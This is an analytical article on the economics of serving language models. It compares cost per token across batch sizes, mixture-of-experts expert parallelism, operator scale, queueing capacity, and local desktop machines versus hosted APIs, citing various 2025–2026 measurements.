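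One of Epoch AI's examples uses FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but each token cost almost three times as much, so the total cost fell only to about a third. That is equivalent to a fivefold fall per year, at the lower end of Epoch AI's range. The price per token can be a poor guide on its own to the cost of an answer, which fell here even though tokens became more expensive.

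Epoch AI says the decline in costs may slow. Below some size, a model may be too small to work well as an agent, however its developers train it. Small models that learned from larger ones also tend to do better on standard tests than in other work, so test results may overstate how fast costs fall.

The two arguments are mostly about different users. At the same list prices, the agent user's day cost 29 times as much as the chat user's. If the cost of a fixed level of ability fell fivefold a year, the same day of agent work would take a little over two years to fall to what the day of chat cost. That decline helps a firm whose agents keep doing the same job with a model that is good enough. A developer who always moves to the newest model and gives it longer tasks pays close to the launch price each time and uses more tokens.

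## Why large operators serve tokens more cheaply

Two companies can run the same open-weight model on the same chips and pay very different amounts per token. A larger operator usually pays less because its servers are idle for less of the day, it fills bigger batches, it needs proportionally less spare capacity, and it gets its chips at lower prices. Batch size matters most for the largest models, because nearly all of them are now mixture-of-experts models.

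### Why mixture-of-experts models need more users

A mixture-of-experts model splits most of each layer's parameters into many small blocks, called *experts*. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each of 58 layers. For each token, a part of the layer called the *router* picks 8 experts, and the next token usually gets a different 8.

In a dense model, a batch of 320 requests puts 320 tokens through every weight the chips read. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so with the same batch each expert handles only 10 tokens on average (320 × 8 / 256), or one thirty-second of the batch. The chips still have to read all of that expert's weights.

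Mazurek and Schreiber (2025), in *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model*, a paper from the German company Aleph Alpha, calculate how many experts a batch uses. If the router picked at random, a given token would miss a given expert with a probability of 31/32, so a batch of b requests would use on average

256 × (1 − (31/32)^b)

experts in each layer. This gives:

| Requests in the batch | Experts read per layer | Experts read per request |
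|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 102 | 6.4 |
| 64 | 222 | 3.5 |
| 128 | 252 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 256 | 0.26 |

Batching 16 requests cuts the weights read per request to a sixteenth in a dense model, but in this mixture-of-experts model it cuts the expert weights read per request only to four fifths. Each new request shares the reading as it would in a dense model only above about 128 requests, when the chips read nearly the whole model at every step. Real routers favour some experts, so small batches read slightly fewer weights per request than the formula predicts.

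Yuan and Long call the factor of 32 the "MoE tax". They calculate that an H100 reaches its critical batch size at about 148 requests on a dense model with 4-bit weights, so DeepSeek-R1 would need 32 times as many, or about 4,700. They estimate that one eight-chip node can hold 2,200 conversations of 32,000 tokens, which looks far too high. At the 70 kilobytes per token that Mazurek and Schreiber calculate, each conversation takes up 2.3 gigabytes. The weights leave about 240 gigabytes free on the node, enough for roughly 100 conversations. This lower figure strengthens Yuan and Long's argument, because it puts a single node even further below the batch size it needs.

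### Spreading the experts over many chips

Operators get around this with *expert parallelism*. They put a few experts on each of many chips and let all the chips serve one large pool of users. In each layer:

1. Each chip runs attention for its own requests, whose caches it holds.
2. The router picks eight experts for each token, and the chip sends the token's intermediate results to the chips that hold those experts.
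3. Those chips read each expert's weights once and apply them to all the tokens that have arrived from across the cluster.
4. They send the results back, and the original chip combines them and moves on to the next layer.

DeepSeek's decode unit of 144 chips works this way. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reproduced the design with the serving program SGLang on 96 H100s, using 72 of them for decode. Each decode chip handled 256 requests, or 18,432 in total, so each expert processed about 576 tokens per step.

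Spreading the experts also frees memory. One expert takes 44 megabytes per layer at 8-bit precision, or 2.6 gigabytes over all 58 layers. A chip that holds 16 experts per layer needs 41 gigabytes for them, and one that holds 4 needs 10. That leaves more memory for caches, so the batch can grow. The 72 chips produced 5.2 times as many tokens per chip as groups of 16, and LMSYS attributes this largely to batches four times as big.

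### Eight chips or ninety-six

In July 2026, Yuan and Long compared what it costs to serve DeepSeek-R1 at different scales:

| Set-up | Output tokens per second | Cost per hour | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s, 16 users at 17 tokens per second | 270 | $21 | $21 |
| 8 H100s, 100 users at 6 tokens per second | 620 | $21 | $9.41 |
| 96 H100s | 267,000 | $252 | $0.26 |

They consider 6 tokens per second too slow to be usable, so they compare $21 with $0.26, a factor of 80. They argue for a particular chip, Skymizer's HTX-301, which is meant for operators too small to fill a cluster. Yuan works for the company ByteFuture, and two Skymizer executives helped with the chip's prices and specifications. Both the $21 and the $0.26 need checking, because a wide gap between them supports the case for the chip.

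The cluster figure agrees with the throughput LMSYS measured, but at that throughput each user gets only about 11 tokens per second and waits two to five seconds for the first one. LMSYS also simulated half as many requests per chip. Each user would then get 17 tokens per second, the same as on Yuan and Long's node, and the cost would rise to $0.34. At DeepSeek's own production rate, with 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user, the cost is $0.39.

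These costs also cover only decode. Yuan and Long apply the decode rate to all 96 chips, although LMSYS used only 72 of them for decode. In DeepSeek's fleet, prefill took up about 42% of the nodes, and including those nodes brings the cost to about $0.68.

Other measurements of small set-ups vary widely. Cognitive Computations' *DeepSeek-R1-AWQ*, the download page for a 4-bit version of the model, lists 30 tokens per second for each of 32 requests on eight H100s or H200s. At $21 an hour, that is about $6 per million output tokens. A result at the same speed in SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* works out to about $4.70, including prefill for 8,000 input tokens per request.

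H100s did much worse in the same test. The figures in SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* come to about $57 at Yuan and Long's hourly price. At 8-bit precision the model doesn't fit on eight H100s, and Garvey (2025) says in *Performance analysis of DeepSeek R1 AI Inference using vLLM on ND-H100-v5* that it needs two nodes. The slower links between nodes may partly explain the poor result.

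Yuan and Long's $21 is therefore within the measured range, but a well-chosen node can be several times cheaper. Compared with the $4.70 and $6 results, the cluster is 7 to 18 times cheaper, not 80, and those nodes also answered each user faster. LMSYS's comparison with groups of 16 chips suggests that wider spreading accounts for a factor of about five, provided there are enough requests to fill both setups.

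Mazurek and Schreiber's model supports the explanation, but not any particular dollar figure. They adjusted it to fit measurements on 32, 48 and 72 chips, and they call some of the adjustments arbitrary. It predicts that 32 H100s would produce more per chip than 72 at very large batch sizes, because they would spend less time communicating. But the 32 chips cannot hold such batches, and in the tests they ran out of cache memory above 1,024 requests. In the model, a guaranteed minimum of 20 tokens per second also limits small set-ups more than large ones.

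### Racks also need full batches

Newer hardware brings much of this benefit within a single rack. NVIDIA's 72-chip racks link B200-generation chips at 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 50 gigabytes per second between ordinary nodes. In SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*, a rack processed 12,587 tokens per second per chip, while a single node in its best configuration processed 4,021. However, the rack handled 2,048 requests at once and the node only 64, at which point the node's throughput was still rising, so the true gap may be less than threefold.

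With few users, the rack loses its advantage. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* replays recorded coding-agent sessions and gives these costs per million tokens, most of which are cached input:

| Speed for each user | B300 nodes | Requests at once | GB300 rack | Requests at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 tokens per second | $0.037 | 12 | $0.009 | 530 |
| 111 tokens per second | $0.073 | 7 | $0.028 | 172 |
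| 151 tokens per second | $0.121 | 2 | $0.179 | 1 |

The two kinds of chip cost almost the same per hour. At 70 tokens per second, the rack is four times cheaper because hundreds of requests share it. At 151 tokens per second, neither machine can serve more than one or two requests at once, and the rack is 48% more expensive.

### Pooling random surges

An operator needs spare places in its batches for random surges, which partly cancel out when there are many users. *The square-root staffing rule* from queueing theory describes the effect. *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016) gives it as

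s = R + β√R

Here R is the average number of requests in progress, s is the number of places the operator needs, and a higher β means that fewer requests have to wait. With β = 2, only a few in a hundred wait:

| Average requests in progress | Spare places | Total places | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 100 | 20 | 120 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 10,200 | 98% |

An operator handling 10,000 requests has 100 times the load of one handling 100, but needs only 10 times the spare capacity. The smaller operator pays for 20% more capacity than it uses on average, and the larger one for 2% more.

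Most of the saving comes early in a fleet's growth. Chen and colleagues simulated a growing fleet and found that the cost of capacity per request had almost stopped falling by 200 requests per second. In *FleetOpt* (2026), the plan for a fleet that mostly serves agents grows from 240 chips to 4,794 when the load grows 20-fold, which is almost exactly proportional. A planner that caps utilisation at a fixed level would also produce proportional growth, so this is only weak evidence that further growth brings no more savings.

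The rule also assumes that users act independently. *Staffing under Taylor's Law* (2023) covers burstier arrivals, for which spare capacity must grow faster than the square root of the load but no faster than the load itself. If spare capacity were βR^0.75, again with β = 2, the operator with 100 requests would need 63% spare capacity and the one with 10,000 would need 20%.

Forecasting errors can matter more than random surges. *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty*, by Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi, studies operators that don't know their average load in advance. If a company expects 10,000 requests in progress and the average turns out to be 11,000, the extra 1,000 requests are five times the 200 spare places it holds for random surges. A large operator needs proportionally as much extra capacity to cover a 10% error as a small one does. The same is true of the daily peak, when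 most users are active at once.

A large operator can also sort requests by length. For chatbot traffic at 100 requests per second, Chen and colleagues needed 14 A100s when every chip had to handle the longest conversations, but 8 when requests of up to 4,096 tokens had a separate pool. Each chip in that pool could process 256 requests at once, compared with 16 in the pool for longer requests. A poorly chosen cutoff can eliminate the benefit. With a cutoff of 512 tokens, the two pools needed 15 chips, one more than without sorting.

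### Cheaper chips, power and caches

Large buyers pay less for the same chip. SemiAnalysis puts an H200 at $1.22 an hour for the largest cloud companies, $1.59 for smaller specialist clouds and $2.05 at retail.

A company that needs enough chips can also design its own. SemiAnalysis estimates that an hour on Google's TPU v7 costs a very large owner $1.03, compared with $1.73 for NVIDIA's B200. The two chips have nearly the same rated speed and memory bandwidth, according to Yuan and Long. The 70-cent difference is about $6,100 per chip per year. A company with 100,000 chips would save over $600 million a year, but one with 1,000 would save about $6 million, which is unlikely to cover the cost of designing a chip. The estimate for OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, is $1.47 an hour, but its cost per token can't be calculated without its speed.

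Cheap electricity gives large operators a smaller advantage. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) puts the power supply needed for a B200 at 2.17 kilowatts, including the data centre's overhead. An operator that pays five cents less per kilowatt-hour saves at most 11 cents an hour per chip, or about 6% of the chip's hourly cost.

Engineers' salaries are another cost that large operators can spread over more chips. Software improvements alone raised the B200's throughput on DeepSeek V4 Pro about 1.7-fold in the six weeks after the model's release, according to Shan and colleagues. On AMD's MI355X, throughput rose more than a hundredfold in about a month, though the first version barely worked. But most of these improvements went into open-source programs, so small operators can use them too.

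Shared caches give large operators less of an advantage than one might expect. A conversation can reuse its own cache on any server with enough storage. Text that many users share stays in the cache only if requests for it keep arriving, but a moderate rate is enough. If requests with the same opening arrive at random once every ten minutes on average, a cache that lasts five minutes catches 39% of them. At one a minute, it catches more than 99%. An operator with thousands of chips also has to send each request to a machine that holds the right cache, or move the cache, which is unnecessary with a single server.

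### Where the savings end

Adding users beyond the critical batch size doesn't make tokens cheaper, and large clusters seem to be close to that point. In the Kimi K2.5 test, SemiAnalysis doubled the number of requests from 2,048 to 4,096 and the decode group from 8 chips to 16. Throughput per chip stayed at about 12,580 tokens per second, though each user got faster answers. In a simulated setting, LMSYS's 9 nodes came within 7% of the throughput per node that DeepSeek reports for 16 nodes.

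One reason is that some weights are not spread out. Every chip keeps its own copy of DeepSeek-R1's attention weights, which take up 11.4 gigabytes, and reads it at each step:

| Chips in the decode group | Expert weights per chip | With attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 41 GB | 52 GB |
| 72 | 10 GB | 22 GB |
| 144 | 5 GB | 17 GB |

Going from 16 chips to 72 more than halves the weights each chip has to read, but doubling the group to 144 saves less than a quarter.

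Exchanging data between chips also takes time. Mazurek and Schreiber calculate that producing one token requires the chips to exchange 11.8 megabytes. With 256 requests per chip, as in LMSYS's test, that adds up to 3 gigabytes per step. Links that achieve 40 gigabytes per second would take about 75 milliseconds to transfer it, and the whole step in the test took about 92 milliseconds. Operators hide much of the transfer time by splitting the batch in two and computing on one half while the other half's data is in transit. Shan and colleagues infer that without such overlap, a smaller DeepSeek model would spend close to half its expert-layer time on communication.

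Uneven load also slows larger groups of chips more. Some experts receive many more tokens than others, and the whole group has to wait for the busiest chip. LMSYS added 32 copies of experts, mostly heavily used ones, which raised decode throughput 2.5-fold and prefill throughput 1.5-fold. It chose the copies using text similar to the test requests, so the gain may be smaller when users change what they ask about. A better way of dividing tokens among the copies added another 0.8% to 7.3% in LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026).

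An operator's total demand can also be a misleading guide to its costs, because requests for different models cannot share a batch. Suppose an operator has 130,000 requests in progress and an efficient cluster holds 13,000. The requests would fill ten clusters if they were all for one model, but if they are spread evenly over 40 models, each model has 3,250 and its cluster is only a quarter full, which makes every token four times as expensive. The operator can use smaller clusters for the less popular models, but it gives up some of the benefit of spreading the experts.

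### How many operators can be large enough?

A firm's *minimum efficient scale* is the smallest size at which it reaches roughly the lowest average cost. Yuan and Long's cluster produces 267,000 tokens per second, enough for about 13,000 simultaneous users at 20 tokens per second each. Its 12 nodes cost $350,000 each, or about $4 million in total.

The estimate of 13,000 simultaneous users is probably too high, because some of the chips have to run prefill and total output falls when each user gets faster answers. With 9 of the 12 nodes on decode at DeepSeek's production rate, the cluster could serve about 6,300 users at once. If each person sends 20 messages a day, gets 400-token answers and spreads their use evenly over eight hours, a cluster that serves 6,300 users at once can support about 450,000 people, and one that serves 13,000 can support about 940,000. Daily peaks would lower both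 totals.

Newer chips let operators serve the same number of users with less hardware. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that decode on a GB200 rack reached 7,583 tokens per second per chip. At that rate, 35 chips could match the output of Yuan and Long's 96.

Yuan and Long conclude that only operators with enormous demand can run such a cluster economically. Most companies serving only their own staff could not, but the cluster is tiny compared with the market. In early 2025, DeepSeek's fleet peaked at the size of 23 such clusters. Running one costs about $2.2 million a year at Yuan and Long's prices, while Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in a single quarter of 2026. A host also doesn't need half a million users of its own, because it can combine requests from many business customers.

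Large and small operators use similar technology. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* reports that the leading laboratories run expert parallelism across many chips in production. Converge Digest lists Baseten, DeepInfra, Fireworks AI and Together AI, all much smaller companies, among the hosts that have used NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to cut their costs by up to a factor of ten.

A popular open-weight model can therefore support many hosts. With ten million daily users, it could fill between 10 and 20 clusters, whether one company owns them or ten do. A model with 50,000 users cannot fill even one cluster, so it is cheapest for a single host to serve them all.

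The largest operators still pay less per chip, but this saves them less than a half-empty cluster would cost them. A specialist cloud pays 30% more per chip, at $1.59 an hour instead of $1.22. If its clusters are full, its tokens still cost less to serve than those of a large operator whose clusters are two thirds full. When a model's weights are secret, its developer decides who may serve it, so the cost of training a competitive model limits the number of operators much more than the cost of a cluster does.

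## Running a model on one's own hardware or in the cloud

Someone who buys a machine for their own use cannot fill its batches or keep it busy all day the way a large operator can. The owner's next token costs only the electricity to produce it, which is often less than a hosted service charges. But the average token is usually expensive, because the owner has paid for the whole machine and uses it for only a small share of its life. A customer who pays by the token pays nothing for idle hours. Patil compares the choice to renting a car or calling a ride, where renting is wasteful for one trip to the shops but good value for a two-week tour.

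### A $4,699 machine and a 27-billion-parameter model

NVIDIA's DGX Spark is a small desktop computer with a GB10 chip and 128 gigabytes of memory. *HyPAIC* (2026), a paper on personal AI computers, spreads the machine's $4,699 price over three years, or $131 a month. Electricity to run it around the clock, at 18.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, raises the monthly cost to $163, which implies a power draw of about 240 watts. The actual draw is probably lower. Voltgrid News' *GMKtec EVO-X2 Power Draw* (2026) reports that the processors of three comparable AMD machines averaged 80 to 105 watts in a Linux review.

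*Does the code compile?* (Ivanov, 2026) reports a speed of 31 tokens per second for Qwen3.8-27B, a dense open-weight model, on ASUS's version of the machine. The model's weights take up 18 gigabytes at 4-bit precision, and the memory delivers 273 gigabytes per second, so the chip can read all the weights only about 15 times a second. To reach the measured speed, it must produce about two tokens per reading, presumably by drafting.

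The machine also has to process the input. According to Yuan and Long's figures, the chip can perform about 125 trillion operations per second. If it reaches 65% of that speed, the share Epoch AI found for larger chips, it can process about 1,500 input tokens per second with this model.

The closest hosted price is for Qwen3.5-27B, an older model of the same size. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gives it as 19.5 cents per million input tokens and $1.56 per million output tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Suppose that cached input costs a tenth of the normal rate, as it commonly does, and that each request has eight input tokens for every output token. A million output tokens, together with their input, then cost:

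| How much of the time the machine is busy | All input new | All input cached |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $187 | $161 |
| 10% | $19.10 | $16.40 |
| 100% | $2.34 | $2.01 |
| Hosted service | $3.12 | $1.72 |

Even a machine that runs constantly beats the hosted price only if most of the input is new. At 10% use, it costs six to ten times the hosted price. The figures in the low-use rows are slightly too low because they leave out the power an idle machine draws. But with cached input, the next million output tokens add only 40 cents of electricity, a quarter of the hosted price. Even an owner who should not have bought the machine therefore has good reason to use it for everything it can do.

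The chat user in the earlier comparison, who sends 20 messages a day, would keep this machine busy for about five minutes a day, or 0.3% of the time, and would pay 65 cents a month for the hosted model. The agent user, who makes 100 calls a day, would need at least 35 minutes of machine time a day and would pay the host about $11 a month, or $65 without a discount for cached input. All three amounts are well below $131.

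### Several agents at once

An owner can use the machine better by running several agents in parallel, which lets it batch their requests. StorageReview, a hardware testing site, ran Qwen3.8-27B on several small computers. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) collects the results, in output tokens per second:

| Machine | One request | Eight requests, total | Each of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
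| Dell with GB10 chip, 64 GB | 11.0 | 35.3 | 4.4 |
| ASUS ProArt GR1X | 13.1 | 40.0 | 5.0 |
| Corsair FlexPrime V20C | 19.8 | 35.4 | 4.4 |

The machines ran different operating systems and software, so the gain on each one is more reliable than the differences between them. On the Dell, eight requests produced 3.2 times as many tokens as one. At the DGX Spark's price and power draw, this gives:

| How much of the time the machine is busy | One request at a time | Eight at a time |
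|---|---|---|
| 1% | $453 | $141 |
| 10% | $46.30 | $14.40 |
| 100% | $5.65 | $1.76 |

Dell's test used prompts eight times as long as the answers. The hosted service charges $3.12 for that mix of input and output. The machine would match that price if it had eight requests in progress for about half of every day. If the hosted service discounts cached input, the machine would have to be busy for most of the day.

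Keeping eight requests in progress would take about 20 agents working without a break, because the model was generating for about 41% of the time during a task in the TraceLab records. At 4.4 tokens per second, the average call's 523 output tokens would take two minutes, which is acceptable for an overnight job but too slow for a developer who is waiting.

The gain from parallel agents can also be smaller when a single request is already fast. Anand D N (2026), in *Getting 101 tok/s from Inkling 2 Mini in vLLM on one GB10*, tuned a different model to produce 101 tokens per second for one request and 195.7 in total for four, a 1.9-fold gain. In theory the gain could be far larger, since Yuan and Long calculate that a DGX Spark needs 229 simultaneous users of a dense model before arithmetic limits it, far more than one household will ever have.

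Agents send long prompts, which put more load on the arithmetic units. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* describes a test that replays recorded agent sessions, in which reading prompts accounts for most of the work. Anand D N's machine took 9.7 seconds to read a prompt of 32,000 tokens, so a typical Claude Code context of 126,000 tokens would take nearly 40 seconds, if not longer. The owner can avoid rereading the prompt by keeping the cache as long as memory allows, whereas a hosted cache may expire during a short break.

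### A cheaper model or a cheaper place to run it

Many calculations that favour a local machine also switch to a different model. *HyPAIC* compares $163 a month for a DGX Spark with $1,836 for Claude Fable 5, for somebody who uses 4 million input and 1 million output tokens a day, with 80% of the input cached. A DGX Spark cannot run Fable 5. At the prices above, a hosted Qwen model would handle the same tokens for about $53 a month. The whole saving therefore comes from switching to the smaller model, and buying the machine reduces it by about $110 a month.

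*Toryx Stratum* (2026), a paper on answering questions about documents, makes a similar comparison for a Mac Studio with Apple's M5 Ultra chip. The Mac costs $9,499, or $3,166 a year over three years. If it answers a million questions a year, each one costs about a third of a cent, which would buy about 800 input tokens of Claude Opus 5.5, fewer than a question about a document usually needs. But the Mac would have to finish a question every 32 seconds, day and night, and *Toryx Stratum* notes that nobody has shown it can.

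### Break-even studies

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, calculated how soon a firm recovers the price of its hardware:

months to break even = hardware price / (monthly API bill avoided − monthly electricity)

They compared nine open-weight models with five commercial ones:

| Open-weight models | Hardware | Months to break even |
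|---|---|---|
| Small (24 to 32 billion parameters) | $2,000 | 0.3 to 3 |
| Medium (70 to 120 billion) | $15,000 to $30,000 | 2.3 to 34 |
| Large (235 billion to 1 trillion) | $60,000 to $240,000 | 4.3 to 69 |

Pan and colleagues assume that the hardware generates tokens at its full rate throughout office hours. For Qwen3-30B on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, this means 114 million tokens a month. The same tokens from GPT-5 would cost $808, so the $2,000 card pays for itself in two and a half months. With fewer tokens, it takes much longer:

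| Tokens a month | GPT-5 bill | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 114 million | $808 | 2.5 months |
| 10 million | $71 | 29 months |
| 1 million | $7 | 24 years |

This undermines their advice to small firms. They recommend the small models to businesses that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month and promise that these businesses will break even within three months, but breaking even that quickly requires about ten times as many tokens.

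The study also assumes two output tokens for every input token. At that ratio, a million GPT-5 tokens cost $7.08. In the TraceLab mix, where nearly all tokens are cached input, a million would cost about 21 cents. A local machine also processes cached tokens quickly, so an agent user may still save money, but a break-even point in total tokens means little unless the user has a similar mix. The study leaves out staff and maintenance costs, and suggests adding them in future work.

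Pan and colleagues assume that Qwen3-30B generates 180 tokens per second on local hardware, which is close to what a single request might get. Patil measured 5,319 tokens per second for the same model on an H100 handling many requests at once. A firm with enough requests to fill a batch would get far more from its card than Pan and colleagues assume, and would break even sooner.

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) uses 30 million tokens a day in its break-even example, or about 350 per second around the clock. At $15 per million tokens, the price it uses for Claude Opus 4.5, a $2,000 card would pay for itself in less than five days. The paper also reports that running a card costs 0.1 to 0.5 cents per million tokens, at least 40 times less than budget API prices. That figure covers only electricity, whereas API prices also cover the host's hardware. Spread over three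 years, the card's purchase price adds 6 cents per million tokens at 30 million tokens a day, and $1.83 at 1 million a day.

### A firm's shared server

A firm can pool its employees' requests, so its server is busier than a personal machine, though far less busy than a large host's. In Patil's experiment, running Mixtral 8x7B at 16-bit precision on two rented H100s cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request per second and $3.16 at five. Patil compared this with API prices of $12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and concluded that the firm's own server is cheaper only above roughly 1.5 to 2 requests per second.

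At such low rates the cost per token is almost inversely proportional to the number of requests, which would put the crossover slightly lower, at about 1.0 for the $15 model and 1.3 for the $12 one. Including the API's charges for input would lower it further. Patil's requests have two input tokens for every output token, and at a fifth of the output price the input tokens would add 40% to the API bill. Discounts for cached input and batch work would raise the crossover.

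Two requests per second is the load from 240 people who each send a message every two minutes, and it has to continue all day and night. If the firm pays for the server 24 hours a day but uses it only during an eight-hour working day, it needs three times as many requests per second during those hours.

Mixtral is an old model and much weaker than Sonnet 4.6, so this comparison reflects the choice of model as well as the choice of server. The firm does worse against hosts of similar models. Patil's node costs about 29 cents per million input and output tokens combined at full load. The line fitted to the cheapest hosts' prices around the end of 2024 implies a price of about 12 cents for a model of Mixtral's size.

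*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that running the same models through a cloud API cost 2 to 26 times as much as running them on an owned server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips. Running Qwen3-235B on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, cost $6.85 on the server and $92.07 through the API. But a test keeps the server busy throughout. If owning is 13 times cheaper at full use, it stops being cheaper once the server is busy less than about 7% of the time. That threshold is 4% for a 26-fold advantage and 50% for a twofold one.

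For ordinary chat, a firm needs many users before renting a GPU saves money. Renting one H100 at Patil's price of $6.98 an hour for eight hours each working day costs $56 a day. The chat user's day costs about 2 cents on the hosted Qwen model, so the firm would need about 2,600 such users to break even. If it would otherwise pay for Claude Opus 4.8, at 44 cents per person per day, it would need about 130. The firm also has to maintain the server. If an engineer who costs $150,000 a year spends a tenth of their time on it, that adds $1,250 a month, slightly more than the rent.

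### Energy per token

A small desktop machine draws little power, but it can use more energy per token than a data-center GPU because it produces few tokens. Ivanov measured 95 tokens per second for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. At 100 to 240 watts, that is 1.1 to 2.5 joules per token. Patil's H100 generated up to 9,271 tokens per second with the similar Qwen3-30B. Even at 700 watts, the most an H100 usually draws, it needed less than 0.08 joules per token. Even if the rest of the server and the cooling double that, the desktop machine uses roughly 7 to 17 times as much energy per token.

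*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) finds that Mac Studios can use less electricity than H100 servers. In its scenario, 174 Mac Studios answer 100,000 questions a day on 24 kilowatts, while 12 H100 nodes need 110 kilowatts. These figures are modelled rather than measured, and each H100 node completes only one question about every ten seconds. The paper assumes that companies use such servers 15% to 40% of the time, and finds that the H100s catch up with the Mac Studios at 85% to 90% use. A firm with few requests may well use less electricity with small machines, but the result does not apply to a large host with full batches.

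Longer contexts use more energy on any machine. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* reports tests in which doubling the context roughly halved the output rate and doubled the energy per token.

### Reasons to run a model locally

Privacy requirements can rule out a cloud model whatever its price. *How and Why We Bought 4x DGX Sparks* (Ellis, 2026) explains why OpenFaaS, a small software company, bought its own machines. With a cloud model, every token goes to the provider, and some providers may keep the text for up to 30 days even if the customer opts out of training. A hospital or law firm that cannot accept this has to weigh the cost of a local machine against doing without a model.

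Ellis found the second pair of machines "painful and hard to justify", but the four together can run models that no single consumer graphics card can hold. At $4,699 each, the four machines would cost $522 a month in total over three years.

An owner also has no weekly limits, and nobody can raise the price or withdraw the model. At 31 tokens per second, the DGX Spark can generate about 2.7 million tokens a day, about 50 times as many as the agent user's model generates. Someone who would otherwise ration their use may value this more than the average cost suggests.

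Owning the machine also avoids paying the provider's profit margin. If serving costs a provider 15 cents per dollar of revenue, as SemiAnalysis estimates for Anthropic, a customer could spend nearly 6.7 times as much as the provider to produce the same tokens and still save money. But customers cannot download Anthropic's models, and competing hosts of open-weight models usually have smaller margins, so avoiding them saves less.

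Someone who already owns the hardware pays only for electricity to run a model, setting aside what the machine could be sold for. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* reports that the model, released in December 2026, runs at about 127 tokens per second on an RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020. If the whole computer draws 450 watts and electricity costs 18.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a million tokens cost about 19 cents.

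*Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second* (Downing, 2026) describes a $1,042 computer that runs Qwen 3.6 35B on three discarded data-centre cards. Spread over three years, the purchase price comes to 11 cents per million output tokens at full use and $11 at 1% use. That is a small fraction of the DGX Spark's cost, though the old cards probably use more power.

Small models are often good enough. Ivanov gave five models six short programming tasks, five times each, and checked the code with hidden tests. Qwen3.8-27B passed 28 of 30, ahead of two larger models, gpt-oss-120b with 26 and a heavily compressed DeepSeek V4 Flash with 25. Six self-contained tasks are weak evidence of how a model would handle long agent sessions in a large codebase, but they resemble many of the small requests that people send to much more expensive models.

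An owner can also send easy or confidential requests to the local model and hard ones to a hosted model. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) examines a version of this in which the large model supplies a hint and the small one writes the rest. Most of the cost in its tests came from the large model's output, so shortening that output saves the most. The paper prices the small model at 0.58 cents per million tokens, based on 17,700 tokens per second on a rented RTX 5090. The hosting company Groq charges about ten times as much for a comparable small model, and a home user sending one request at a time would not reach that speed.

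Suppose a developer spends $13 a day on Claude Code and moves half of the work to a DGX Spark. Over 21 working days, this saves about $136 on Claude Code, which covers the machine's monthly cost of $131 but not its electricity as well. Sending the same work to a hosted Qwen model would cost about $5 over the same period, so the developer would save almost as much without buying a machine.

### The memory shortage

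Local machines became much more expensive in 2026. Digital Matters' *Local AI Hardware Prices Nearly Doubled in 2026* (2026) attributes this to AI data centres, which compete for the same memory, and NVIDIA gave the memory shortage as its reason for raising the DGX Spark's price. These are some prices for machines with 128 gigabytes:

| Machine | Earlier price | Price in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
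| Framework Desktop | $1,999 | $3,449 |
| GMKtec EVO-X2 | $1,999 | $3,500 |
| Minisforum MS-S1 Max | $2,299 | $3,799 |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark | $3,999 | $4,699 |

By the end of November, GB10 machines were hard to find even at $4,699. According to Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026), manufacturers' American shops had them in stock at $7,901, while ASUS's $5,999 version had sold out. At $7,901, the machine in the first example, running at full capacity, would cost $3.61 per million output tokens with new input, instead of $2.34. It would then be more expensive than the hosted price of $3.12 at any level of use. A buyer who only wants to run a 27-billion-parameter model needs less memory, and NVIDIA has introduced a 64-gigabyte DGX Spark.

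Apple's high-memory machines are also scarce. In March, the company stopped offering the Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory and raised the price of upgrading from 96 to 256 gigabytes by $400, to $2,000. The newer M5 Ultra model again offers up to 512 gigabytes, but Tom's Hardware reported a wait of 13 to 15 weeks and a price of at least $12,300 for the version it tested.

Hosted prices did not rise with memory prices. Digital Matters notes that Anthropic cancelled a September price increase for Claude Sonnet 5, from $2 to $3 per million input tokens and from $10 to $15 per million output tokens. Hosts also pay more for memory, but they spread the cost of holding a model's weights across thousands of users, whereas a private owner pays all of it.

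The shortage can also raise the cost of keeping an old machine. Somebody who bought a Framework Desktop for $1,999 might now be able to sell it for more than that, and counting only the electricity as the cost of running it leaves out this opportunity cost.

### What a local owner gives up in quality

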